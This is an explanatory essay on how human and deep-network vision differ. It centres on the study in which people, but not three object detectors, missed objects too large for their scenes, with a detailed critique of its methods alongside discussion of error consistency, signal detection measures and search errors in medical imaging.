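# How humans and deep networks fail at different visual tasks: missed giant objects and adversarial images

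## What is compared when people and networks look at the same image

In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) found that people searching a picture for an object often miss it when it is far too large for the scene, while three neural networks built to find objects do not. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that small changes to images, computed to fool networks, also shifted the answers of people who saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds.

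People and networks respond differently to the giant toothbrush but agree, at least slightly, on the doctored photograph. How much we can infer from this about how similar human and machine vision are depends on exactly what we compare, and explaining that requires some background on both.

### What a network takes in and puts out

A deep neural network for vision takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (for red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by others, called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The networks in both studies are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small sets of weights at every position, so they process an edge in the corner of the picture the same way as an edge in the middle.

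A classifier outputs one number per label, and these numbers add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. Elsayed and colleagues used ten classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 narrow classes. For a photograph of a dog, such a classifier might output 0.7 for "Chesapeake Bay retriever", 0.1 for a similar breed and much smaller numbers for the rest. The output does not include the dog's location in the picture. Most people could not name the breed, so to compare the classifiers' answers with people's, Elsayed and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the dog breeds to get one for "dog".

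An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a probability. Two of the three detectors in the giant-target study, Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, first propose regions that probably contain an object, then compute a probability for every category within each region. The third, YOLO, computes boxes and probabilities in one step. Detectors usually also discard boxes that overlap heavily, so that they don't report the same toothbrush several times. All three had learned 80 categories from Microsoft's COCO collection of cluttered everyday scenes, so they have no label for any other kind of object and cannot report it.

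The weights typically start random, and a training program adjusts them. The program feeds in a photograph that people have labelled and computes a penalty from the output, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the probability on the correct label. A *p* of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a *p* of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and changes all the weights slightly that way. It repeats this over an enormous number of photographs. For a detector, the penalty also grows when the boxes are in the wrong place.

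People define the right answers in this kind of training, but the network can reach them using any regularity in the photographs that lowers the penalty. Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, describe a picture of a tabby cat rendered with the skin texture of an elephant. People call it a cat, but a standard ImageNet classifier labelled it "Indian elephant", presumably because texture had predicted the labels well in its training photographs.

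### What the eye and the brain do differently

A network receives the whole image at once and at uniform resolution, whereas human vision is sharp only around the point of gaze and gets steadily coarser further out. Elsayed and colleagues put the sharp zone at about the central five degrees of the visual field (a thumb at arm's length covers roughly two). Their pictures were 14.2 degrees wide, and the search scenes of Eckstein and colleagues were 28.2 degrees wide. For a person looking at the middle, the sharp zone therefore covered about a third of the picture's width in the first study and less than a fifth in the second. Fine detail outside that zone can change a network's computations without affecting the person.

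Blur is only part of the trouble with peripheral vision. Neighbouring objects also interfere with one another there, an effect that vision scientists call crowding. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, give the usual rule of thumb: clutter harms recognition when it lies within about half the object's distance from the point of gaze. A toothbrush ten degrees away would suffer from anything within five degrees of it. (The rule is too simple. Adding more clutter sometimes makes the object easier to recognize again, and many networks fail to reproduce this.)

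People compensate by moving their eyes in quick jumps, called saccades, a few times a second. A one-second search allows only a handful of looks, so where they land matters a great deal. A picture shown for 65 milliseconds disappears before the eyes can move.

Time also matters because the brain keeps processing an image after its first pass. In that pass, signals from the eye sweep forward through the visual areas, one after another. This feedforward pass is fast, and it is the part that most resembles a network's computation. Wardle and Baker report that researchers can tell from recordings of the brain's magnetic field which object a person is looking at within 100 milliseconds of its appearance. When a degraded object appears in a scene that helps to identify it, the benefit of the scene shows up only at around 320 milliseconds, which suggests that later areas are sending signals back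 to earlier ones (feedback). Partly hidden objects also take longer. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, along with a great many loops within areas (recurrence). Their ten classifiers had neither. The team used short exposures partly because a brief picture leaves the brain less time for this later processing.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. Its pattern of errors looked essentially like that of an ordinary feedforward network. One network is not enough to settle whether feedforward networks differ from people because they lack loops, but recurrence alone evidently does not guarantee human-like mistakes.

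### Scoring the answers

In a search task, the observer reports whether a target is present in an image. Reporting a target that is there is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target that is not there is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of target-present images in which the observer reports a target, and the false alarm rate is the share of target-absent images in which the observer reports one.

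A hit rate by itself means little, since a person who says "yes" to everything never misses. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two things that both rates mix together: how well the observer can tell the two kinds of image apart (sensitivity) and how ready the observer is to say "yes" (bias). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the reasoning. Each image produces some amount of evidence in the observer. The amount varies from trial to trial in a bell curve, with a higher average when the target is present, and the observer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a certain level, the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

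d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose a woman looks for a toothbrush in 200 pictures of bathrooms, half of which contain one. She finds the toothbrush in 84 of those 100 pictures and mistakenly reports one in 16 of the others. Her d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. In a second round, she must pay a dollar for every toothbrush she misses, so she says yes more often and gets 93 hits and 31 false alarms. Her hit rate has risen by nine points, but her d′ is 1.48 − (−0.50), still about 2, so she is no better at telling which pictures contain a toothbrush.

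The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. If they do not, d′ shifts with bias. The formula also gives infinity when the hit rate is perfect or the false alarm rate is zero, so researchers often adjust the counts slightly before calculating d′.

The user of a detector also sets a criterion. A box labelled "toothbrush" with probability 0.5 counts as a hit only if the user's threshold is 0.5 or lower. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms, just as a looser criterion does for a person. This matters for the giant-target study, in which Eckstein and colleagues compared people's hit rates with the detectors' raw probabilities.

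Failing to report something is also different from failing to see it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had people judge the arms of a briefly flashed cross, and on one trial a red line appeared nearby without warning. Afterwards, 28.6% of them said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told these people that there had been a line, and they had to say whether it was on the left or right. 63.6% picked correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So people counted as missing something can still have a fair amount of information about it that they were too unsure, or too cautious, to report.

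The left-or-right question is a forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of the answers offered. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 1 divided by the number of answers. It is 50% for cat or dog, about 6% for the 16 categories that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used, and 0.1% for a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet labels. A score of 60% is therefore much more impressive with 1,000 labels than with two. A forced choice does not always remove bias. In a companion experiment, Nartker and colleagues asked whether the line was red or blue, and people leaned towards "blue".

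### Same score, same errors, same reasons

Accuracy shows which of two observers gets more images right, but not whether they get the same images wrong. Ten photographs of cats and dogs are enough to illustrate the difference.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Classifier | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

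The person and the classifier both score 80%, but they share no errors. If they check each other's work, they disagree on exactly the four photographs that one of them got wrong, so comparing their answers reveals every mistake. If the classifier had instead failed on photographs 3 and 7, as the person did, it would still have scored 80%, but the comparison would have revealed none of the mistakes.

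The example shows only what is possible. Such a table can't show that person and classifier work differently, because two unrelated observers who each make two errors in ten will share none of them 62% of the time. Real comparisons need far more images. The usual measure is error consistency, which discounts the overlap expected by chance given the two observers' accuracies. It is 1 when two observers err on exactly the same images, 0 when their errors are unrelated, and negative (down to −1) when their errors overlap less than expected by chance, as in the table. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that even with 400 images, the uncertainty in this measure spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known benchmark. When they reanalysed published results, the gap between people and machines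 held up, but many of the reported differences between networks did not.

That gap appears in several kinds of experiment. Wardle and Baker describe one in which people, monkeys and networks identified 24 kinds of object, such as zebras and calculators, against unrelated backgrounds. All three tended to confuse the same kinds of object, but the networks' errors on individual images did not match people's. More recently, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several families of current models on distorted photographs. People still agreed with one another about which images were hard more than any of the models agreed with people.

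More accurate models do not necessarily answer more like people. One test in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores models' answers on silhouettes against both the true object and the most common answer of ten people, and the two scores diverge.

Two observers can fail on the same image and still give different wrong answers, because a photograph has one correct label and many incorrect ones. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) makes this point when it separates which images a system gets wrong from what it calls them. The evidence on the second measure is more favorable to the models. Xu and colleagues found that when a model and a person both misidentified a mildly distorted photograph, several models gave the person's wrong answer nearly as often as another person would have.

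A person and a network can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that return the same list by different steps. According to them, similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one. For example, a person and a detector might both miss a toothbrush on a sink, the person because they never looked at the sink, and the detector because it drew a box around the brush but gave "knife" a higher probability. Both would appear as the same miss in a table of errors. Only a further experiment could tell them apart, such as giving the person more time or removing the knives from the training photographs.

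Test conditions can also create differences. Lonnqvist and colleagues take up a proposal to make comparisons fair by limiting networks in the ways that people are limited, limiting people in the ways that networks are, and matching the tasks. Elsayed and colleagues limited both, blurring the edges of the image before it reached their classifiers and showing it to people only briefly. Eckstein and colleagues let people move their eyes freely for one second, while the detectors received the entire scene in full detail. People might have missed giant objects because they never looked straight at them, so the experimenters recorded where each person looked.

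## The experiment on missed giant objects

The eye recordings were one of several precautions in Eckstein and colleagues' experiment, in which 60 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each completed 42 trials. In each trial, a word such as "toothbrush" appeared, followed by a cross. After the student had looked steadily at the cross for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, a computer-rendered scene replaced it for one second, during which the student could look anywhere. The student then marked on a ten-point scale whether the object had been there and how sure they were. The researchers told students that the chance of a target was 50%, but did not tell them that some objects might have an unusual size.

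The scenes covered 14 kinds of object, including toothbrushes, parking meters and computer mice. Each kind appeared in three scenes, in a different colour and from a different angle each time. The team made five versions of every scene but showed each student only one, so nobody could remember a target's place from another version.

| Version of the scene | Target's size on the screen | Does the target fit the scene? | Scenes per student |
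|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | normal | yes | 7 |
| Mis-scaled | 3 to 4 times normal | no | 7 |
| Whole scene enlarged | 3 to 4 times normal | yes | 7 |
| Normal, no target | – | – | 14 |
| Whole scene enlarged, no target | – | – | 7 |

The normal and mis-scaled versions differ only in the size of the target. The toothbrush is in the same place on the sink, against the same background, but is larger in the mis-scaled version. This should make it easier to find, since people searching for simple shapes such as circles make fewer errors when the target is larger than the surrounding objects. If they do worse with the larger toothbrush, some other effect of the enlargement has outweighed this advantage.

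People might miss the mis-scaled target because an object that large on the screen is hard to take in at a glance. The version with the whole scene enlarged tests this explanation, because its target is exactly as large on the screen, but the sink and the taps have grown too. If people find the target there and miss it in the mis-scaled version, its size on the screen can't be the reason. One weakness of this control is that enlarging a picture pushes much of it past the edges, so people have fewer other objects to search through.

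### What people missed

The students missed mis-scaled targets about 13 percentage points more often than normal ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Each student saw seven mis-scaled targets, so this is only about one extra miss per student. When the whole scene was larger, the students found the target nearly every time.

Sensitivity (d′) was 2.09 for normal targets and 1.68 for mis-scaled ones, a drop of about 20%. Eckstein and colleagues call this a 24% difference, which is correct if one divides the gap of 0.41 by the lower value rather than the higher one.

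Both values of d′ use the same false alarm rate, because a normal scene and a mis-scaled scene are the same picture once the target is removed. The false alarm rate therefore cancels out of the difference, and comparing d′ adds nothing to comparing hit rates. The comparison can't show whether people failed to notice the giant toothbrush or noticed it and decided that it didn't count, maybe because they took it for a decoration. Scenes with a giant comb and no toothbrush would have helped, because they would have given a false alarm rate for giant objects. The students' confidence ratings might help too, because somebody who saw the object and hesitated would probably answer near the middle of the scale, but the paper reports only hits and misses.

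The eye recordings rule out the simplest explanation, that students were looking elsewhere. When students missed a target, their gaze had come about equally close to it in both conditions (0.12 degrees closer for the mis-scaled targets, a difference well within chance). In trials where students had looked within two degrees of the target, a margin that allows for eye-tracker error, they still missed 24% of the mis-scaled targets and 12% of the normal ones, a gap almost as wide as the one across all trials.

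People can look at a spot without examining the object there. The giant toothbrush lay where a normal one would, so a student checking the sink could easily look at it while still searching for a small toothbrush. This is roughly the explanation Eckstein and colleagues propose, in which the brain quickly works out from the scene how large the target should be, then favours evidence at that size.

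Another possibility is that some of the rendered objects were just hard to recognize, and that people normally identified them with help from their usual size and setting. To check, the team showed the targets alone on a grey background, at their mis-scaled size, to 105 people online and asked them to name each one. For 30 of the 42 objects, more than 80% of those asked gave the right name. When the team repeated the main analysis with only these 30, students had missed 16% of the normal targets and 29% of the mis-scaled ones, so the gap was still 13 points. (The three groups of namers were very uneven, with 76, 17 and 12 people. For a third of the objects, the 80% criterion therefore rests on 12 people.)

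The wrong relative size probably lowered detection by somewhere between 13 and nearly 29 points. Thirteen is probably too low, because the mis-scaled targets were also larger, which made them easier to find. The gap of nearly 29 points between mis-scaled targets and equally large targets in enlarged scenes is probably too high, because the enlarged scenes had less in them to search. People missed fewer than a third of the giant targets, which is what "often" in the paper's title refers to.

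The effect also seems to wear off. When Eckstein and colleagues grouped the trials into blocks of seven, the deficit persisted across five blocks and shrank in the last. However, each block contained only about one mis-scaled target per student, or some 70 across all 60 students, and the paper includes no statistical test of the change. Gradual learning is still plausible. In *Visual Search*, a 2020 workshop talk, Eckstein said that people who go through many such trials work out that the experimenter is tricking them and adjust.

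Many people know this work from a photograph of a bathroom with two toothbrushes, a normal one near the sink and a huge blue one on the wall. UC Santa Barbara's announcement, *In Plain Sight*, opens with the photograph and invites readers to find both. The photograph is a good demonstration but weaker evidence than the experiment, because readers may stop looking once they have found the first toothbrush. In the experiment there was never more than one target, so a student who missed the giant toothbrush had no other to find.

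### The same scenes given to three detectors

Eckstein and colleagues then ran Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO on the rendered scenes, using versions that other researchers had trained and released. Only three of the 14 kinds of target (toothbrush, parking meter and computer mouse) were among the 80 categories these detectors had learned, which left 12 images from the human experiment. The paper does not explain the figure of 12, since three kinds of object with three scenes each would make nine. To get a larger set, the team rendered 31 more scenes, not shown to the students, with targets that the detectors could label.

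Among the boxes that overlapped the target in each image, the team kept the one with the highest probability for the right category. They averaged these probabilities separately for the normal and mis-scaled scenes, and plotted the averages beside the students' hit rates for the 12 shared images. The detectors' average probability did not fall when the target was mis-scaled.

This way of scoring spared the detectors the search. The experimenters knew where the toothbrush was and checked what the detector had made of that spot. If the detector had also drawn a box around a towel rail and labelled it "toothbrush" with a higher probability, its score would have been the same. A student who made that mistake in a scene without a toothbrush would have added to the false alarm rate. (The team examined one detector's false alarms separately, on a few photographs.)

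### Problems with the comparison

A detector's average probability can stay the same while its hit rate falls sharply. Suppose a detector gives the toothbrush a probability of 0.6 in each of ten normal scenes. In the mis-scaled versions, the probability rises to 0.9 in five scenes and falls to 0.3 in the other five. The average is still 0.6, but a user who accepts boxes with a probability of at least 0.5 would get ten hits in the normal scenes and only five in the mis-scaled ones. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the averages alone don't rule it out.

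A fairer method would set each detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms as often as people did in scenes without a target, then compare hit rates or d′. Anyone can still try this, since Eckstein (2017) made the images, the students' responses and the detectors' probabilities public in *Data from "Humans but not Deep Neural Networks Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes"*.

More seriously, the paper reports no detector results for the scenes enlarged as a whole. Detectors generally do better on large objects. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), which introduced the version of YOLO in the test, lists scores on COCO photographs by object size. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

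| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (version 2) | 5.0 | 22.4 | 35.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 7.7 | 26.4 | 37.1 |

Large objects in photographs are often different things from small ones (more buses, fewer spoons), so the table doesn't show what happens when one toothbrush grows. Still, a larger toothbrush should be easier for a detector to find, so its probability might have stayed level because the larger size raised it and the poor fit with the scene lowered it. Suppose a detector gives a normal toothbrush 0.6, one enlarged along with its scene 0.9, and a mis-scaled one 0.6. The poor fit would have lowered the probability by 0.3, but a comparison of only normal and mis-scaled scenes wouldn't show this. The enlarged scenes reveal such an effect in people, but that comparison is missing for the detectors.

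Any harm that a target's relative size did to the detectors' performance was too small, on average, to cancel the benefit of a larger target, whereas in people it was large enough. The data therefore don't show that relative size has no effect on the detectors.

### Detectors built to find objects at any size

The result is not very surprising, because engineers had worked hard to make these detectors handle objects of different sizes. A toothbrush takes up more of a photograph when it is close to the camera, and a useful detector has to find it at any distance.

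Ren, He and colleagues (2015) solved this with reference boxes in *Faster R-CNN*. Their program first resizes a picture so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. At every position on a grid, it then considers nine boxes, in three shapes and three sizes, and calculates how likely each is to contain an object and how to adjust its edges. The square boxes are 128, 256 and 512 pixels wide, so the largest is four times as wide as the smallest. Eckstein and colleagues enlarged their targets by about the same factor. A toothbrush that matches a small box at its normal size can match a large one when enlarged.

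R-FCN (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2016) finds candidate regions in the same way, and its next step removes most of the remaining information about size. It divides every region into a grid with the same number of cells, for example seven by seven, so a region four times as wide has cells four times as wide. Each cell gets a score for how well it matches the corresponding part of an object. For a toothbrush, the top left cell is compared with the toothbrush's top left part, and the region's score for "toothbrush" is the average over the 49 cells.

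Redmon and Farhadi trained YOLO on images of varying size, with the training program picking a new size between 320 and 608 pixels after every ten batches. This teaches the network to tolerate changes in the size of the whole picture, but the toothbrush and the sink always grow or shrink together, so YOLO could in principle have learned to rely on their relative size. In his 2020 talk, Eckstein said he found YOLO's result surprising because the network processes the whole image at once. Many other detectors process parts of the scene separately, which might explain why they don't use how the parts fit together.

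Even a detector that has learned to use the surroundings may not be able to use them when the target is larger. In one version of Faster R-CNN, the network that proposes regions bases each proposal on a patch of the picture about 228 pixels wide. A patch that size around a small toothbrush includes part of the sink, but one in the middle of an object 500 pixels wide contains only the object. Enlarging the target might therefore make it easier to recognize but harder to compare with its surroundings, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

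These details limit how far the result generalizes. The three networks had a similar purpose, and all had learned from the same collection of photographs. Their behaviour says little about classifiers, which have no boxes to resize, or about a detector with a deliberate penalty for implausible sizes. (According to Eckstein's talk, version 3 of YOLO also showed no drop for objects that were too large.)

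### Time and sharpness of vision

The students also had a one-second limit and a narrow zone of sharp vision, while the detectors had neither constraint. Faster R-CNN starts with about 20,000 reference boxes for a 1,000-by-600-pixel picture, and R-FCN scores 300 candidate regions in its second stage. A person who could inspect 300 parts of a bathroom would presumably find the giant toothbrush.

Blurry peripheral vision and a short deadline make it unfair to compare how well people and detectors did overall, but they don't explain why people did worse on the larger targets. Both should hurt the search for a small toothbrush at least as much as the search for a giant one, and the students missed more giant targets even when they had looked at them. The time limit may still be necessary for the effect, because it forces people to rely on quick guesses about what is worth a closer look. Varying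 the display time from, say, half a second to ten seconds would show how much the limit matters, but Eckstein and colleagues used only one duration.

The finding about people is therefore better supported than the contrast with networks. Without warning and with one second to search, people were less likely to report an object that was too large for its scene, and neither its size on the screen, nor where they looked, nor poor rendering explains this. It is less certain how far the finding extends beyond these 14 kinds of object, because the statistical tests account for variation among students but not among scenes, and only about ten students saw the mis-scaled version of any one scene. The paper's title refers to "deep neural networks", but the experiment shows only that three detectors from 2015 and 2016 did not, on average, assign lower probabilities to a few kinds of object when those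 objects were too large.

### Commentary and follow-up experiments

In a commentary in the same issue of the journal, *Visual Attention*, Wolfe (2017) agreed that people searching real scenes use their knowledge of how large the target could plausibly be, and that computer algorithms typically do not. A person looking for a cat, for example, would rule out a six-foot object. Wolfe suggested that perhaps algorithms should use this knowledge too.

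No other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of the search experiment. The closest independent evidence supports the proposed mechanism and comes from *Scenes Modulate Object Processing Before Interacting With Memory Templates* (Gayet and Peelen, 2019). The study tested 71 people using the Ponzo illusion, in which depth cues make one of two equally large objects look farther away and therefore bigger. While participants held an object of a certain size in memory, objects whose *apparent* size matched it drew more attention than objects whose apparent size did not, even though both took up the same space on the retina. So the brain seems to adjust an object's size for the surrounding scene before comparing it with what the person is looking for. The mechanism that Eckstein and colleagues propose needs some such adjustment, because a large image of a toothbrush could come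 from a giant toothbrush or a very close one. But Gayet and Peelen did not test whether people miss giant targets.

Members of the original group looked for the effect in the brain. In *The transverse occipital sulcus and intraparietal sulcus show neural selectivity to object-scene size relationships* (2021), Welbourne, Jonnalagadda and colleagues scanned 14 people while showing them objects in rendered scenes, at their normal size or up to four times too large or too small. In half the pictures the team resized the object, and in the other half they kept the object's size on the screen constant and changed how much of the scene was visible around it. Two areas, one that responds to scenes and one involved in attention and eye movements, responded less strongly to objects that were too large or too small. Surprise is an unlikely explanation, because unexpected objects usually increase brain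 activity.

The objects shown in the scanner always appeared where the participant was looking, so the weaker responses fit the earlier finding that people miss giant targets even after looking at them. But the experiment doesn't show that the weaker responses cause the misses, because the participants weren't searching for the objects. Their only task was to detect the trials in which no object appeared.

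## Whether missing a giant object is a defect or the cost of a useful strategy

Eckstein and colleagues don't think that anything has gone wrong in a person who misses a giant toothbrush. They call such misses an unwanted by-product of a strategy that makes people better at searching in general. Their argument runs as follows:

- People work out from the scene how large the target should be, and favour objects of about that size.
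- This lets them quickly dismiss objects that resemble the target but have the wrong size, so they raise fewer false alarms.
- Targets of the wrong size are rare outside the laboratory.
- People who search this way therefore avoid many false alarms at the price of a few misses.

There is good evidence that people predict the target's size, but much less that doing so saves them false alarms.

### How one calculation rejects both a keyboard and a toothbrush

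The argument is easiest to follow as a calculation with odds, for which all the numbers here are invented. Suppose a person searching a room glances at something that might be the target. The odds are the probability that it is the target divided by the probability that it is something else. Bayes' rule takes the odds before a closer look and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of that evidence if the thing is the target, divided by its probability if the thing is something else. (Multiplying the factors assumes that appearance and size are independent once we know what the thing is.)

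Suppose a person looking for a phone sees a dark rectangle beside somebody's hand, and the odds that it is a phone start at 1 to 4. Phones are eight times as likely as other things to look like that, so the odds rise to 2 to 1. A person who stopped here would report a phone. But the rectangle is five times as large as the hand. Perhaps one in 1,000 phones is that large compared with its surroundings, and one in five of the other things that might be there. The factor for size is then 0.001/0.2, or 1/200, which lowers the odds to 1 to 100. The person rightly ignores the object, which is a keyboard.

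With the same factor for size, a real toothbrush fares little better.

| What the person is looking at | Starting odds | Factor for appearance | Odds before size counts | Factor for size | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, in a search for a phone | 1 to 4 | 8 | 2 to 1 | 1/200 | 1 to 100 |
| Normal toothbrush | 1 to 4 | 40 | 10 to 1 | 3 | 30 to 1 |
| Giant toothbrush | 1 to 4 | 100 | 25 to 1 | 1/200 | 1 to 8 |

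The giant toothbrush gets a higher factor for appearance than the normal one because a larger object shows more detail. But its size changes the odds from 25 to 1 in favour to 8 to 1 against, so the person looks elsewhere.

With a milder penalty of 1/10, the odds would be 1 to 5 for the keyboard and 2.5 to 1 for the giant toothbrush, so the person would get both right. People can therefore use size without missing every giant object. But the evidence from appearance varies from one glance to the next, so any penalty will make them reject some real targets. This fits the experiment, in which students still found more than two thirds of the giant targets. It also suggests that misses should become rarer with more time, because a long, careful look could raise the factor for appearance from 100 to 10,000, which would leave odds of 12.5 to 1 in favour even with a penalty of 1/200.

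### Whether people predict the size of what they are looking for

Some of the best evidence comes from a laboratory that was not involved in the giant-target study. Gayet and Peelen (2022), in *Preparatory attention incorporates contextual expectations*, scanned the brains of 24 people as they prepared to search photographs of rooms. A letter told them to look for either a melon or a small cardboard box, and a green bar marked where in the picture it might appear. The marked place was either 1.5 or 3 metres away in the room, and at 3 metres the object would be half as wide on the screen. In half the trials no objects appeared, so in those trials the scanner recorded only people's preparation.

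The researchers also scanned the same people while they looked at large and small melons and boxes on a plain grey background, and trained a program to tell melons from boxes in those recordings. They then applied it to the recordings of people preparing to search. In the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, the program could reliably tell which object a person was preparing to find, but only if it had learned from pictures that matched the object's apparent size at that distance. Someone who expects a melon across the room apparently prepares for a small melon. Gayet and Peelen note that people may instead prepare for different features at different distances, such as a melon's texture when it is close. Under either interpretation, the preparation takes the scene into account. Gayet, Battistoni and colleagues (2024) also concluded in *Searching near and far* that what people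 look for depends on viewing distance.

These recordings concern what people do before they find anything to look at. In *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context*, Peelen (2025) separates this guidance, which leads people to a candidate, from verification, in which they decide whether the candidate is the target. Eckstein and colleagues describe the search strategy mostly as guidance. But the students they tested missed giant targets about twice as often as normal ones even after looking at them, so size probably affects verification as well.

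The brain-imaging study by Welbourne and colleagues is relevant to verification because people were already looking at the spot where each object appeared. Of the ten objects, five were normally small, such as a teacup and a frying pan, and became too large for the scene, while five were normally large, such as a sofa and a bus shelter, and became too small. Each scene appeared without its object for two to three and a half seconds before the object was added for half a second. The delay let the brain get used to the scene, so that the scanner could pick up the response to the object.

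Five of the seven brain areas the team examined responded less, on average, to mis-scaled objects, but only the transverse occipital sulcus and the intraparietal sulcus responded less both when objects were too large and when they were too small. A face-responsive control area showed no effect.

To rule out other differences between the pictures, the team used a model with separate weights for the object's size on the screen, its real-world size, how much of the scene was visible and how well the object matched the scene. The match still mattered, and in the same two areas the spots most sensitive to it were also unusually selective for it.

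Welbourne and colleagues favour an explanation similar to the calculation above, in which nearby objects of a suitable relative size multiply the brain's response to an object. The sink would then boost the response to a toothbrush of normal size but not to a giant one. They also consider an alternative, that objects that fit together may form a group and so compete less for the brain's limited resources. The people in the scanner weren't searching for these objects, so the brain seems to register relative size even when it isn't needed for a search. "Strategy" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because people apparently do this without choosing to.

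### Whether it saves them false alarms

For this part of the argument, Eckstein and colleagues used five pairs of photographs from the internet. One photograph in each pair contained the target, which was an airplane in two pairs and a cell phone, a sports ball or a toothbrush in the others. The other photograph contained no target, but had an object that Faster R-CNN had misidentified as the target. For example, the detector gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a person's hand was a cell phone. Its probabilities for the real targets were similar to those for the look-alikes, and sometimes lower.

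The team then showed all ten photographs to 60 people online. Each person read the name of the target, saw the photograph for one second with a red box around the object the detector had picked, and answered whether the box contained the target. People rarely mistook the look-alikes for the target.

The team chose the five photographs of look-alikes because they illustrated the detector's error. They show that the error occurs, but not how often. Measuring that would require a large set of photographs that were not chosen to illustrate it.

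The result also doesn't show that people rejected the keyboard because of its size. They could have got the same score by noticing that it has rows of keys and no screen, unlike a phone. The red box also marked the object, so people didn't have to search for it. Size should be most useful in a hurried search, when a person has to decide what to look at more closely from a blurry impression at the edge of vision.

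A better test would use the same look-alike at two sizes. In his 2020 talk, Eckstein gave the example of a big broom that might look like a toothbrush. An experimenter could put a broom in a bathroom scene, either at its usual size or shrunk to the size of a toothbrush, and count how often people searching for a toothbrush say they see one. If people use size to dismiss look-alikes, the small broom should fool them more often. The original search experiment measured how often expecting a certain size makes people miss a target, but it couldn't measure whether that expectation helps them reject look-alikes, because the team had not put any in the scenes without a target.

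Still, knowing a target's likely size probably does help people search. Eckstein and colleagues point out that blur and crowding make objects away from the point of gaze easy to confuse with the target, so people should benefit from this knowledge even more than a detector would. They also cite evidence that information about likely size can reduce false alarms in detectors.

### How rare wrongly sized targets are

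Eckstein and colleagues say that people don't often encounter targets of the wrong size in the real world, but they give no figures. The claim is surely right for toothbrushes, but toys, scale models and billboards are common. A child's bedroom, for example, may contain a dozen finger-length cars.

Most of these examples support the argument, because in everyday life an object of the wrong size usually isn't what a person is looking for, even if it has the right name. Someone looking for their car doesn't want to find a toy one, and someone who wants to brush their teeth can't use a toothbrush a metre long. The students' task was unusual because only the name counted.

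In his talk, Eckstein described another human habit that looks like a weakness only on a narrow task. People and a network watched videos filmed around a university campus and had to say whether Ian, Amanda or neither of them appeared. Erasing the faces made people do much worse and hardly affected the network, whereas erasing the bodies made the network do worse and hardly affected people. Eckstein suggested that people concentrate on faces partly because faces also reveal a person's mood and direction of gaze, which didn't matter for the network's task. Faces also stay the same from day to day, whereas keeping track of everyone's clothes would take a lot of memory.

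### Misses that come from not looking

Researchers in medical imaging often sort misses by where the reader's eyes went. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the classic scheme: in a search error, the eyes never land on the target; in a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second; and in a decision error, the reader studies the target at length but still doesn't report it. Students who looked at a giant toothbrush and missed it made a recognition or a decision error.

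A later study from Eckstein's group, *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets* (Lago, Jonnalagada and colleagues, 2021), compared searches of single images with searches of three-dimensional stacks, in which the viewer scrolls through many slices of the same volume. Breast screening increasingly uses such stacks, and the artificial breast images in the study had about 100 slices. A stack contains more information than a single image, and a convolutional network did better with stacks. People did worse with them when the target was small, like a speck of calcium, and often missed targets they found easily in a single image. Twelve radiologists also had high miss rates for small targets in the stacks. People didn't have this problem with large targets, which they can notice out of the corner of an eye.

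The eye recordings show why. In UC Santa Barbara's *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, people looked through only about half of the search area but reported exploring as much as 80% or more. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree when people search single images. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography lie in areas the radiologist didn't search.

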